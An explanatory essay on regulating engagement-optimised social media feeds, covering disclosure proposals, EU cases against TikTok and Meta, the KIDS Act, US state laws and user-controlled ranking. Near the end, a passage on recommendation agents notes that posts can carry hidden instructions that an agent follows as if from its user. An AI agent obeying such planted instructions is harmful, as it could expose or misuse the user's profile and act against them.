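The proposals on defaults go beyond scrutiny. American platforms would have to give minors a feed optimised for "long-term value" unless they chose otherwise, and a feed without personalisation if the company knew too little about what minors value. In countries whose law allows it, the long-term default would apply to everybody. The group defines long-term value as what people want on reflection. Companies could learn this through surveys, settings or other means, but they would have to rely on what users say rather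 than on behaviour alone. The law would set the general direction of the objective and leave the company to work out the rest. This would limit the company's freedom, but it would protect users more than anyone else, since a person can be lastingly content with a feed that misinforms them.

The EU could adopt part of this programme under existing law. Cooper and Chapman, in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, propose using holdout results in the DSA's risk assessments and audits.

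### Australia's safety-first version

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published a position paper in May 2026 that overlaps with these proposals. *Recommender Systems* (2026) calls on platforms to tell users, regulators and researchers about their design choices, the objectives of their algorithms and the outcomes. This covers more than the DSA's "main parameters", but the paper does not specify how to report weights or how long experiments should last. It cites *Better Feeds* repeatedly, so its agreement with that work is not independent support.

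The Commissioner cares more about safety than about users' considered preferences. On this view, people should not have to understand a recommender system to avoid harm from it, and platforms should rank for qualities such as authoritativeness or diversity, alongside engagement or instead of it. According to a footnote, deciding which sources are authoritative needs consultation and public scrutiny. That caution is warranted, because the US Supreme Court warned against judging the mix of speech, and a regulator who favours authoritative sources comes closer to doing so than one who asks to see the weights.

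The Commissioner can already compel certain companies to report on how they meet the government's safety expectations, and can publish the results. The Australian government has also promised a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take steps against foreseeable harm. Disclosure would then help the regulator enforce a duty, whereas the purest version of the case for scrutiny relies on disclosure instead of a duty.

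### Secrets, spam and paperwork

A ranking formula can be a valuable trade secret, and competitors would read whatever a company published. Moehring and colleagues suggest publishing quartiles instead of exact weights, and would consider exceptions for targets that reveal an unreleased product. But quartiles are less precise, and might not have revealed X's large cut to its reply weight. The DSA instead gives different people different levels of access. Under the 2025 regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing researchers, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as working inside a secure system that the data never leave. X has since published exact weights, which suggests that at least one company can operate without keeping them secret.

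Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful records are often the most intimate. A list of everything someone has watched may reveal their politics, an illness or their sexuality. Researchers can learn much without such lists. Holdout results are totals across many users, and regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online without any data from the platforms. For questions that do need individual records, the regulator can require a secure system that logs every access. Each additional research team still adds some risk of a leak, which would do the most harm to the users whose records were exposed.

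Publishing weights would also help spammers and others who post for profit or influence. Many already learn by trial and error what a feed rewards, as European political parties appear to have done after Facebook's change in 2018, but publication would make this quicker. That is a good reason to keep spam detection secret but a poor one to hide targets or outcomes, since knowing that a team's target was 46 minutes a day would not help anyone push a post up the feed.

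Disclosure can also satisfy the law without informing anyone. Cooper and Chapman report that, in the first round of DSA audits, platforms had interpreted "main parameters" differently. The eSafety Commissioner finds similar inconsistencies in how platforms define and collect data, and wants common terms and minimum standards of evidence. Outside researchers are an important further check because each company writes its own risk assessment and pays its own auditor, as Verfassungsblog (2023) argued before the researcher-access rules were complete. Söderlund and colleagues add that the new rules will achieve little unless overseers use them.

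Even well-informed overseers may lack the power to change an objective. Facebook largely kept its measure of meaningful social interactions despite its own researchers' warnings. Supporters of disclosure expect more from public knowledge, because journalists, users and legislators can act on it. Moehring and colleagues think that the duty to publish would itself push companies towards goals they can defend. YouTube's decision in 2019 to recommend fewer videos about false cures, which followed years of outside criticism, gives this view some support. But a company that earns its money from attention could also publish a target of 46 minutes a day and keep it despite criticism.

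## The case for legal limits on engagement optimisation

A duty to disclose lets a company keep a harmful goal as long as it admits to it. Supporters of legal limits think some goals should be unlawful, just as a shop may not sell a toy that small children can choke on, even with an accurate warning label.

### Feeds as unsafe products

The comparison with products suits feeds in several ways. Users cannot inspect a ranking system before they use it, whereas the company has years of test results. The harm that critics describe comes from ordinary use rather than misuse. A company that accepts less viewing for the sake of safety earns less from advertising, and may fear that its rivals will be less careful. A law that binds every platform reduces that disadvantage. When Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a law to protect children online in September 2026,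 she said addictive features were too often a business plan for making money from children's attention, according to StartupCafe's *Ce include noul regulament UE pentru protecția minorilor în mediul digital*.

The comparison is also imperfect because a loose button endangers any small child who swallows it, while a feed is different for every user, and the recommendations that keep one teenager awake may help another find friends. So a law has to define the defect. It could be the objective, such as maximising viewing time; a feature, such as endless scrolling; or a result, such as hundreds of similar videos in a row. The choice matters because a ban on endless scrolling can leave the ranking formula unchanged.

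### A right not to be manipulated

Product safety justifies limits for children more easily than limits for adults, who are usually free to waste their own time. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, offers a reason that could justify both. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022) he argues for a moral right not to be manipulated, and thinks people with different moral views can accept it. People who care most about autonomy will object that a manipulator does not treat others as able to decide for themselves. People who care most about welfare will object that people generally know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a choice that bypasses their judgement will probably serve them worse.

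Sunstein compares some manipulation to theft. The law already forbids taking things by force or by lies, and he thinks it should also forbid taking them by manipulation. A manipulative feed would mostly take time from its users.

A general legal right not to be manipulated would be hard to apply, because songs, jokes and good shop windows also influence people without much deliberation. Sunstein recognises this and would start by banning particular practices. Infinite scroll is a fairly good candidate because it removes the point where a person would otherwise decide whether to continue. Maximising viewing time is a harder case, because a system with this objective treats an hour someone is glad to have spent the same as an hour they tried to cut short. It doesn't take their judgement into account, but it isn't designed to defeat it either. The charge of manipulation becomes much stronger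 once the company has evidence that people want to stop and cannot, and keeps the objective anyway.

### The February and July findings on addictive design

The European Commission relied on a similar idea on 6 February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that constantly "rewarding" people with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive use.

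The Commission alleged that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require. It said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system, but it did not specify how the ranking should change. Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law* reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok said it would challenge them by every available means.

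On 10 July the European Commission made much the same case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), but went a little further on ranking. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Because that phrase doesn't specify how to measure the change, Meta could halve the weight on comments and claim to have complied, even if the order of posts barely changed.

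According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta found to breach EU laws with 'addictive' Instagram, Facebook designs* (2026), Meta replied that the Commission had not accurately considered the significant steps the company had taken to protect teenagers. Meta's reply addresses only part of the finding, which concerned users in general and named vulnerable adults as well as minors.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

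On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against the ranking system behind TikTok's "For You" feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system, and that they knew of no similar enforcement anywhere. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, a person who interacts with one type of video gets more of it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes that this repetition can increase anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

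Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. A single video of what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but officials said hundreds or thousands on the same theme can harm a vulnerable viewer. Removing individual videos cannot solve that problem, because each one is allowed.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok refers to "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing of permitted material may harm wellbeing (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, designed to avoid recommending a run of similar videos. The report doesn't state how much repetition they allow. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "medium", based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But as Isola points out,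 dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so removal figures don't show whether it works.

The Commission concluded that TikTok's tools for changing the feed did not work, because refreshing it helped only briefly and pressing "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission attributes this to the algorithm giving more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find.

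The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents independent researchers from checking them. Such tests can more easily show that a feed is repetitive than that the repetition makes people ill, since unhappy people may also seek out sad videos.

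Martin also recounts the case of Chase Nasca, an American boy who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. Before his death he had watched many TikTok videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg reported that, according to an internal TikTok review, he had been in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not establish that the feed caused his death or that the changes would have prevented it. It does show a risk of the long-term holdouts that Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run every year, because some users have to stay on a version that the company may suspect is worse. A platform could reduce that risk by giving everyone an important safeguard at once, but it would then learn less about whether the safeguard works.

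According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distorted how the platform works and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

### How firm the legal ground is

All three cases are still preliminary. TikTok and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), the November finding was the Commission's fifth accusation against TikTok under EU rules, and the Commission had not yet fined the company. A company can also end a case by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did over advertising transparency in December 2025.

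Verfassungsblog's article argues that the July findings are legally doubtful because Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement optimisation. A public authority should punish only what the law has made reasonably clear, and in the article's view it is doubtful that Meta could have worked out from those provisions that it had to turn autoplay off. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks first, and has done so for the protection of minors, but not for addictive design in general.

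Defenders of vague duties argue that legislators cannot foresee every design feature, and that companies could evade a fixed list by inventing new ones not on it. The Commission's case also seems stronger on ranking than on autoplay. The DSA's explanatory passage about correcting recommendation criteria, though not binding, gave TikTok some warning that its use of viewing time could come under scrutiny.

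Even if the Commission wins, users will have to wait. In its case against X, the Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, the two TikTok decisions would come around July 2027 and April 2028, with Meta's in between, and appeals could add years. For this reason, Verfassungsblog's article treats preliminary findings largely as leverage that may lead a company to accept a redesign a court might not have ordered.

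### The KIDS Act

More specific legislation would avoid much of this dispute. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would apply to social networks, video platforms, games and chatbots, among other services. Its age limits drew the most attention. Children under 15 would not be allowed to open their own accounts on social networks with risky features, though a guardian could set up a restricted account for a 13- or 14-year-old. Recommendations based on profiling count as a risky feature. Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that every large platform has at least one such feature, so the limit would in effect apply to all of them.

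The rules on design would do more to change ranking. Article 9 bars social media and video platforms from operating in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The practices it identifies include endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards that users lose if they do not keep returning (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

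Descriptions of the rule on recommender systems differ. Commission officials told journalists that the law would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend things to children. A company could satisfy that version by adding survey answers to its ranking formula with a tiny weight. National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* describes a stricter duty. Platforms would have to give priority to what a minor explicitly asks for, always offer a feed without profiling, and by default turn off recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, which companies infer from behaviour such as how long someone watches. This version would therefore set a real limit on what the recommender can optimise for.

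The Commission has a practical reason to regulate design instead of content. Dreyer explains that judging what children may see has traditionally been a matter of culture, which the EU's member states control. Settings and recommender systems work in much the same way whatever people post, so the EU can regulate them under its single market powers. Regulating design also spares regulators some judgements about speech. If a rule limits long runs of videos about sadness but not about chess, someone has to decide which subjects are dangerous. A rule against using viewing time to recommend videos avoids that decision because it applies to every subject.

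The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must first agree on a text, and either may weaken it.

### Should addictive features start switched off?

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would give adults some protection as well. Users would have the right to switch off certain features where a company intends a design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that effect. According to National Law Review, these features include autoplay, content that runs without pauses, notifications unrelated to a user's own activity, and rewards for returning at set intervals. An authority would not need to prove that a breach had distorted an average consumer's decision.

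The proposal does not define "excessive", and almost any successful feature encourages use. But companies test their products constantly, and according to National Law Review, their records will probably settle many disputes. A company that refined a feature until users spent more time on its product will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect.

Adults would have these features until they turned them off. In a December 2023 resolution, the European Parliament had instead called for attention-seeking features to be off by design, with a simple way to turn them on. The Commission also seems to be stricter with Meta, since it wants the company to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

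The default matters because most people keep it. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that the DSA makes it offer, according to an official quoted by Világgazdaság. Supporters of turning personalisation off by default can argue that people who scroll compulsively are among the least likely to look for a setting. Defenders of leaving it on can answer that most people like the personalised feed and that the law should not inconvenience all of them to help a minority. The 0.2% figure does not show which side is right, because people may ignore a setting if they are content or if they have never seen it. A fairer test would assign the default at random, make switching equally easy in both directions, and ask people some months later which version they would keep.

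Whichever default is chosen, the right would not cover the ranking formula. If a person turned off continuous play, the next video offered could still be the one they were most likely to watch for a long time.

### New York and California

National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) reports that many American states now have laws to protect minors online, often under challenge in court, and that Congress considered several bills in 2026 but enacted none.

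New York passed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024. It requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving under-18s an "addictive feed" or sending them notifications about one between midnight and 6 a.m. The law defines a feed as addictive if it selects or orders other users' posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions that include posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, published draft rules in September 2025 on how platforms could check ages and obtain consent. The rules would cover platforms whose users spend at least a fifth of their time on addictive feeds. The law takes effect 180 days after the rules become final.

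California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) has a similar definition and also allows personalised feeds with a parent's consent. Nelson and Davila both let this central rule on feeds stand for now. But Davila blocked the limits on notifications at night and during school hours, and the appeals court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Until the end of 2026, the Act applies only to users a company actually knows to be minors. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to find out whether users are minors.

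A second California law, AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, removes the option of parental consent for younger users. It bars platforms from providing personalised feeds or autoplay to anyone under 16, with penalties of up to $50,000 per affected child for a knowing violation, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Covered Platform Age Restrictions and Establishes e-Safety Advisory Commission*. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, considers it stricter than Australia's rules or the DSA. But unlike Australia, which bans accounts for under-16s, California still lets platforms offer them accounts without the addictive features.

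These laws restrict personalisation, which is not the same as engagement optimisation. Suppose a platform showed every 15-year-old in California the same fifty videos, chosen because teenagers on average watched them longest. That feed would be entirely engagement-optimised but would probably fall outside the definition, since it uses no information about the individual user. A feed ranked by each teenager's answers to a survey about what is good for them could fall within it, unless an exception applied. One advantage of the definition is that outsiders can check whether two users see different feeds much more easily than they can find out what a formula rewards.

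### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can also penalise a company after its design has injured someone. The Los Angeles trial at which jurors saw Instagram's "milestones" for daily use was a test case for thousands of similar claims. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features like infinite scroll and autoplay had hooked her and worsened her depression and her distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Meta blamed her difficulties on other parts of her life, and Google argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media.

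On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal.

K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on design because Section 230 makes it hard to sue over users' posts. The verdict shows that a jury can accept the comparison with unsafe products. It is much weaker evidence that engagement optimisation harms young people in general, because the jury was deciding one woman's case and the features she complained of worked together. An award of damages also doesn't identify which signal a company should stop using. Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar awards would give them a financial reason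 to find out.

The threat of litigation has already led to some changes. In late August 2026 Meta agreed to a court-enforced settlement with default time limits and safer default settings, according to Mondaq's *EU Kids Act*. *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* (Stonelake, 2026) argues that the settlement proves such requirements are feasible but that a law imposing them broadly would not survive constitutional review. Stonelake, a former Meta director who is suing the company, is hardly neutral, but the point about feasibility holds because Meta would have little reason to promise a court something it could not build. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, though Commission officials told journalists that it deals with the recommender system in less depth than their own case does.

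### What takes the place of viewing time

A small example with invented numbers shows how banning one signal changes a value model. Suppose a system predicts how long a user will watch a video and how likely they are to like it or press "not interested". For video A, about dieting, it predicts 40 seconds of viewing, a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of "not interested". For video B, about football, it predicts 20 seconds, 6% and 1%. The company gives each second a weight of 0.01, a like 1 and "not interested" −2.

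| Signals in the formula | Video A | Video B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time, likes, "not interested" | 0.40 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.34 | 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.24 | A |
| Likes and "not interested" | 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 | B |
| Likes, "not interested", finishing the video | −0.06 + 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | A |

When the formula includes viewing time, the user's probable objection to dieting videos barely affects the ranking. Removing viewing time lets that objection put the football video first, which is the result the Commission wants. In the last row, the company obeys a ban on viewing time but adds a very similar measure, the predicted chance that the user will finish the video, with a weight of 0.5. That chance is 60% for the dieting video (A) and 30% for the football video (B), so the dieting video returns to the top.

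A ban on all implicit signals, as in the stricter reading of the KIDS Act, would close that gap, but it would leave the company short of information because most people who watch a video don't press anything. Likes and comments would then count for more, and Facebook's experience after 2018 suggests that people who want to be seen would learn to provoke them. A company might also keep using viewing data indirectly. Even if viewing time has no weight of its own in the ranking, a model can use a person's viewing history to predict what they will like, so a regulator would have to say whether it was banning the prediction, the history or both.

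A complete ban also risks forbidding something useful. YouTube's "valued watchtime" uses viewing time but corrects one of its main faults with surveys. A ban would rule it out and might push YouTube back towards ranking by clicks.

If regulators tested results directly, companies would have more freedom to find a good formula. Isola argues that a safeguard against rabbit holes is effective only if it reduces how often and for how long people receive recommendations that harm them through repetition. A regulator could create test accounts that linger on dieting videos, press "not interested" and count how many more are recommended over the following days. Crash tests similarly measure what happens to the passenger and leave the car's design to the manufacturer. The regulator would still have to decide which subjects count as harmful, and a company might train its system to recognise test accounts.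 Testing whether "not interested" keeps working would avoid the first problem, because the user chooses the subject.

### From children to adults

Children are protected mainly because they have limited ability to judge risks and control their habits, and because the law has long let parents or the state decide some things for them. An adult can choose to spend an evening on TikTok and regret it without anyone having wronged them, so the reasons for a rule protecting minors do not justify applying it to everyone.

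Rules for minors can still affect adults. Under the KIDS Act, a platform would have to apply the design duties to every user unless it had established that they were over 18. An adult who preferred not to prove their age would get a feed built for teenagers, although users could override many of the defaults, according to Mondaq's article. The burden on adults is fairly small if the age check is private and reliable, but larger if they must give an identity document to a company they do not trust.

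Adults also have a claim to protection. Dieting videos can still harm people with eating disorders after they turn 18, which is why the Commission's cases under the DSA refer to vulnerable adults. Some advocates would go further and limit engagement optimisation because it may damage politics, but the TikTok case gives them little support. When journalists asked whether rabbit holes might also contribute to radicalisation, officials said they had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

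Sunstein's argument fits adults best where a platform overrides a choice they have made. Someone who presses "not interested" on dieting videos and keeps receiving them can object without relying on anyone else's view of how they should spend their time. A law could require platforms to honour that choice without deciding what adults ought to watch. A general ban on optimising feeds for viewing time would protect the same person, but it would also change the feeds of millions of adults who may be content with what they see.

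## The case for letting users choose the ranking

Supporters of user choice think companies and legislators are wrong to pick one goal for everybody's feed, as they tend to do. A woman who uses Facebook to keep up with her sisters can reasonably want a different ranking from a man who uses it to follow the news, and either may want to see political arguments at lunchtime but not at midnight.

Letting users choose also avoids some of the problems of state control, because a government that requires platforms to offer a choice does not have to decide which posts deserve attention. In *My Feed, My Way* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says of his government's plan, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." Spreading the decision among many people may also protect speech. When a few companies rank what everyone reads, a government that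 dislikes an opinion only has to pressure those companies.

Supporters of user choice hope that rankings people choose deliberately will serve them better than rankings based on how they scroll. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what people pick from the options in front of them and their "considered preferences", meaning what they would pick with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Proposals for user choice differ mainly in how much of the ranking they let users control.

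### Settings and resets

The weakest form of user choice keeps the company's formula and gives users some influence over it. Substack, a newsletter platform, recently announced sliders for topics, post length, and audio and video. TikTok has topic sliders and keyword filters. According to NDTV's *Your Social Media Feed Is About To Change Forever*, the filters now use AI to catch synonyms, so a user who wants less home decoration also gets fewer renovation videos.

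Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the interests it has inferred for them and lets them edit the list. Ranking systems represent posts as lists of numbers that users can't interpret, but Instagram explains that a language model can now give a cluster of similar posts a name, such as "men's fashion".

Instagram also lets users clear their recommendations. Personalisation then starts again from what the user does next, so someone who always stops at dieting videos could end up with much the same feed.

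### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Under Article 27, a platform with several ranking options must also let users change their choice directly and easily.

The law does not require the alternative to be any good. As under California's rules, a feed that uses no personal data can still reward engagement. YouTube users who switch off profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history, according to EDRi, a digital-rights network that has filed a complaint about it.

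A Dutch court has ruled on how easy the choice must be. The campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta before the Dutch election of October 2025. According to *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026), the group argued that the option of a feed without profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram and did not last. The apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved from one part of the app to another. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam court found Meta in breach of Articles 27 and 38 of the Act.

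It can be harder to tell whether a setting works at all. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes TikTok's auditors at KPMG as saying they could not get enough evidence to determine whether changing the options had properly altered recommendations throughout the audit period.

### Australia's prompt

Under an Australian government plan, users would not have to search for the setting that controls their feed. The draft Digital Duty of Care law, released for consultation on 8 September 2026, would require social media platforms to notify every new and existing user over 16 about their default feed. Users could choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one with only posts from the friends and creators they follow. Companies that break the duty of care could face penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

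PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026) reports that people could change their minds "over and over" about using the algorithms, according to the communications minister, Anika Wells. The Trump administration has said it will confront Australia over the rules.

The choice would still be coarse. Users who like discovering strangers' posts but do not want a feed ranked by viewing time would have to give up those posts to avoid that ranking. The government's outline also does not specify how platforms must order posts from followed accounts, so platforms could presumably keep ranking them by predicted engagement.

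### Middleware and Bluesky

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed "middleware", under which a platform would still host posts, but each user would choose among competing independent services to rank them. One person might choose a ranking from a civil rights organisation and another a family-friendly one.

Efforts to let users choose the ranking have mostly stalled on the large platforms. Lazar and colleagues blame the platforms' refusal to share behavioural data, which the platforms justify on grounds of both competition and data-protection law. An outside developer can still reorder posts on the user's own device, but only posts the platform has already chosen to send.

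Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, is the main exception. It runs on an open protocol, a public set of technical rules that lets outsiders build services on the network. Since 2023, anyone has been able to publish a "custom feed" for others to use. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses data on 88,302 of these feeds and interviews with 24 people who make them and two developers of feed-building tools.

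Most custom feeds are simple and very small. They typically gather every post that contains a certain word or hashtag, such as the name of a board game. The researchers used a feed's likes as a stand-in for its subscribers, since the network does not reveal who reads it. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

One creator precomputes a personal feed for each reader from the accounts that reader follows, and another wrote a system that has had to serve a million people at once. But only three of the 24 creators had built their own infrastructure, and many of the others struggled even with keyword rules. Bluesky also has an advantage over outside developers because it decides how prominently the app displays custom feeds, and its Discover feed has been able to learn from clicks and views that they could not see. One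 creator said, however, that the company had recently begun to share such data.

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, a feed that the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta released in September 2026. It lets anyone with a Bluesky account see how their feed works and adjust it, and is meant to spare them the programming.

### Asking for a feed in plain language

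Sliders and keywords can't express a wish such as "posts that are funny but not mean". Language models can interpret such a request, but having one read a platform's billions of posts for every request would take too much computation. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs less computation and test it on films.

The researchers first had a language model write requests that real users of a film-rating site might plausibly make. A second model rated how well particular films fitted each request, which produced 220,000 examples. They then trained two smaller models on these examples to reproduce the ratings. As in X's search for candidate posts, one model produces a list of numbers for the user's side (here, the request) and the other produces one for the item, and multiplying the two lists gives the estimated fit. The system can calculate the films'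 numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model. This makes the system fast enough to search the whole catalogue instead of reordering a shortlist.

The estimated fit then enters the value model as one more term:

score = engagement score + control weight × fit with the request

The control weight determines how much the user's request affects the ranking. In the earlier example, the dieting video (A) scored 0.34 and the football video (B) scored 0.24 when the formula included viewing time. Suppose the user asks for less about dieting and more about sport, and the model rates each video's fit with that request at 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

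| Situation | Video A (dieting) | Video B (football) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control weight 0.1 | 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35 | 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 | A |
| Control weight 0.5 | 0.34 + 0.05 = 0.39 | 0.24 + 0.45 = 0.69 | B |
| Control weight 0.5, after the user has watched more dieting videos | 0.84 + 0.05 = 0.89 | 0.24 + 0.45 = 0.69 | A |

In the first row, the platform accepts the request and the order does not change. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could let users set the control weight, but by default the company would choose it, probably through A/B tests.

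Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, tried the system. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The largest difference was in how easily they could express what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2). Requests did not significantly increase the effort they reported. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

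That last result is encouraging for companies that fear user control will reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate loss. The participants were film enthusiasts, some recruited through personal connections, and they came to the task intending to choose something. People opening TikTok on a bus often have no such intention. The study also set the control weight at 0.995. If the two weights add up to one, as the paper's description implies, moving up one place in the ranking by fit counted for as much as moving up 199 places in the ranking by engagement. The study therefore shows that people like a system that follows their requests closely, but reveals little about one that balances requests against engagement.

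### When a request conflicts with later behaviour

Facebook introduced a system of the second kind on 13 October 2026. Users can add topics to a "Your algorithm" page, or describe in their own words what they want more or less of, and recommendations change within the same session. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that the ranking combines this text with everything the company already understands about what a person enjoys, but it does not state how much the text counts. Kumari's *Tired of AI slop?* (2026) observes that Facebook's ranking systems still determine which content people see.

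The last row of the table shows why the weight matters. The user has not withdrawn the request, but after more dieting videos the system predicts 90 seconds of viewing instead of 40, which outweighs the request. The European Commission alleges something similar about TikTok's "not interested" button.

Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, even if the user reads a related article. A softer "show less" could keep adapting to behaviour, provided the platform makes the difference between the two clear.

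There is some reason to let behaviour eventually override a user's settings. People forget their settings, and a user who banned football in January may be glad to see the World Cup in June. An expiry date handles this better than letting the setting weaken without telling the user. Requests on Threads, Meta's text-based network, originally lasted three days, and users can now choose one, three or seven. Seven days is short for someone recovering from an eating disorder, though, and the technology allows a longer option.

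### Agents that recommend on the user's behalf

Lazar and colleagues propose moving recommendation off the platforms altogether. Each person would have a language-model agent, software that can browse and use other tools, to find things worth reading. It might collect new research from archives and specialist forums, follow friends across Bluesky, Threads and LinkedIn, and put everything into one feed. The user would tell it what to look for, ask why it had chosen something, and correct it.

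The argument rests on an agent's ability to read or watch a post itself. A conventional recommender learns what a post is like mainly from how millions of people reacted to it, so the company with the most users has the best data. An agent doesn't need a record of everyone's behaviour, so a small company could in principle offer one as good as a giant's. Lazar (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" in an earlier paper, *Frontier AI Ethics*.

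As Lazar concedes, big platforms would undoubtedly try to keep the agents out, so the agents would most likely start on open networks. There is also a security risk. A post can contain hidden instructions that an agent follows as if they came from its user, and a hijacked agent would hold a detailed profile of that user. Lazar and colleagues reply that this threat is serious but not clearly worse than the status quo. That seems too quick, because an agent may be able to act for people, while a bad feed can only show them things. They also accept that whoever supplies the agents could end up with finer control over users than platforms have now. If the supplier made money from advertising through the agent, that would bring back the incentive the agent was meant to remove.

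### How many people would choose

All of these proposals depend on people making a choice, and most people do not make one. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use existing controls, and only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, however, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could, according to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*.

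Australia's notification would help show how much of that gap comes from people never finding the setting, since everyone would see the question. Wells expects that "lots of people will want to choose the algorithm". Most experts consulted for The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred personalised recommendations to be off until users asked for them, though they thought this would provoke a fierce backlash from the companies.

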